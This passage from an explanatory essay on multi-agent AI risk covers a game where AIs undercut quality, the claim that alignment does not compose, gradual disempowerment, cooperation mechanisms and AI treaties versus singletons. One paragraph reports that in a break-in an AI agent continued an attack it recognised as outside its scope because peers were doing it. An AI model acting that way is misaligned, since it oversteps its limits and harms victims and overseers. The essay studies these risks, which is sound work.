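| 6 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When both choose 7, A can raise its payoff from 9 to 10 by dropping to 6. B's payoff then falls to 6, and B would do better by dropping as well. Once both are at 6, B gains by going down to 5, and the same incentive applies at each level until both reach 0. At that point, an AI that raised its quality alone would lose its half of the bonus and get nothing. Both choosing 0 is therefore the only equilibrium, although both AIs would much prefer 7.

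An AI that undercuts by one step loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. A bonus below 2 would stop the AIs from undercutting each other, but only while the steps are this large. If they could lower quality by a tenth at a time, even a bonus of 1 would lead them to the lowest quality. Making AIs almost perfectly aligned therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

People don't always play this way. In experiments by Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) on a similar game, players mostly chose high numbers when the bonus was small and low ones when it was large. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms based only on a player's own payoff to end up at 0.

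In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally that alignment "does not compose". If researchers must still align a group of AIs after aligning each member, the members' alignment hasn't carried over to the group. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions. In one study he cites, Shen and colleagues built organisations of AI agents from models trained to follow the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics.

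Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so bad group behaviour might come partly from flaws in each agent. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but carried on because its task seemed impossible and its peers were doing it. A better-aligned agent would presumably have stopped.

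Großmann's argument doesn't really support a singleton. A dominant AI might consist of a million copies that had to work together, and it would still affect human institutions in ways that nobody foresaw. His argument also counts against MIRI's plan to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment, because he thinks people will have to keep managing the problem as society changes.

#### Losing control gradually

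*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, that need weakens.

If a government got 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, it would be in serious trouble if a third of the country's workers emigrated, so it would have a good reason to keep them content. If the 80 per cent came from taxes on AI companies instead, the government could ignore workers much more easily. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, the companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and the news, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

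People could keep their votes and property even when nobody needs their work, as pensioners do now, but their legal rights would protect them less if everyone who enforces those rights answered to institutions that no longer need the public. Pensioners today live among workers who expect to grow old, and they depend on a state that still needs those workers.

The MIRI draft would slow this process by stopping AI from becoming more capable, but companies could still replace workers with existing models. A treaty could also limit how countries use AI, for example by requiring human judges and soldiers. Such a treaty would have to cover competing countries, because a country that kept expensive human workers might otherwise fall behind.

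### How AIs and institutions could cooperate

Conitzer and Oesterheld present their game as a reason to study cooperation, and they review several ways to achieve it. The most familiar is repeated play. Suppose each developer in the Safe/Fast game chooses Safe until the other cheats, and always chooses Fast after that. Neither developer then gains by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least one in two.

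This works for trade but not for a decision that ends the game, such as launching a nuclear war or building an AI that takes control. Cooperation can also be fragile. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, small changes in conditions could suddenly turn a network where everyone cooperated into one where nobody did.

For dangers that arise only once, players can give up their options in small steps. Two countries with 100 warheads each might take turns scrapping ten, checking each time that the other has done the same, so that neither is ever more than ten behind. Countries could put AI chips under inspection in the same way. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest building up to their treaty in stages.

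Unlike people, AIs may also be able to read each other's code. In one method, a program cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on for about 100 levels on average, until one level cooperates unconditionally and all the others copy it. Against an opponent that always cheats, a program using this method cheats 99 per cent of the time.

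The method needs proof that the code shown is the code that is running. Companies and armies will be reluctant to reveal their systems, and it is hard to predict a large neural network's behaviour from its weights alone. AIs that read each other's code would therefore need something like the inspections in the draft treaty.

Institutions can also change the AIs' payoffs. If a regulator in the quality game split the bonus equally whatever the AIs chose, dropping from 7 to 6 would lower an AI's payoff from 9 to 8. A minimum quality of 7 would also prevent the drop. Großmann wants governments and developers to keep monitoring AI's effects after release, and to hold whoever deploys an AI agent responsible for what it does. Such measures can't prevent every failure, but people could revise them as they learned, which is hard to do with rules a singleton has locked in.

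### When a treaty becomes a singleton

An ordinary treaty isn't a singleton, because members can leave and it covers only a few subjects. For an AI treaty to always hold, its enforcers would have to find every secret project, stop members from leaving and prevent a war over something else from breaking up the coalition. If a dispute about taxes or borders threatened the treaty, they would need the power to settle that too. They would then be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if they were all human and rarely interfered in anything except data centres. They would not need a ruler, just as the self-enforcing moral code does not.

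People who want a singleton and people who want a permanent treaty therefore both want something that can reliably stop a dangerous project anywhere in the world. They disagree about who should decide, how to divide the power and whether anyone could undo the arrangement.

A company that built a dominant AI might leave the decisions to a few programmers or to humanity's extrapolated wishes. Under the MIRI draft, an executive council would decide, with only the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say in changing the rules, so that the council can react quickly. India or Brazil might reasonably ask why they should obey rules that two rivals wrote. A larger council would be fairer, but any member with a veto could hold up a response to an emergency.

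Dividing power lets each government check the other. The draft lets the United States and China carry out their own inspections, so neither has to trust the other or a central agency. If one began to abuse the system, the other could expose it or withdraw. Other countries have much less protection if the two governments abuse the system together.

A treaty is also easier to undo than a dominant AI because its members can withdraw. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could require several years' notice and keep a departing member's chips under inspection during that period. A longer notice period would delay a new race but also make a bad treaty harder to escape.
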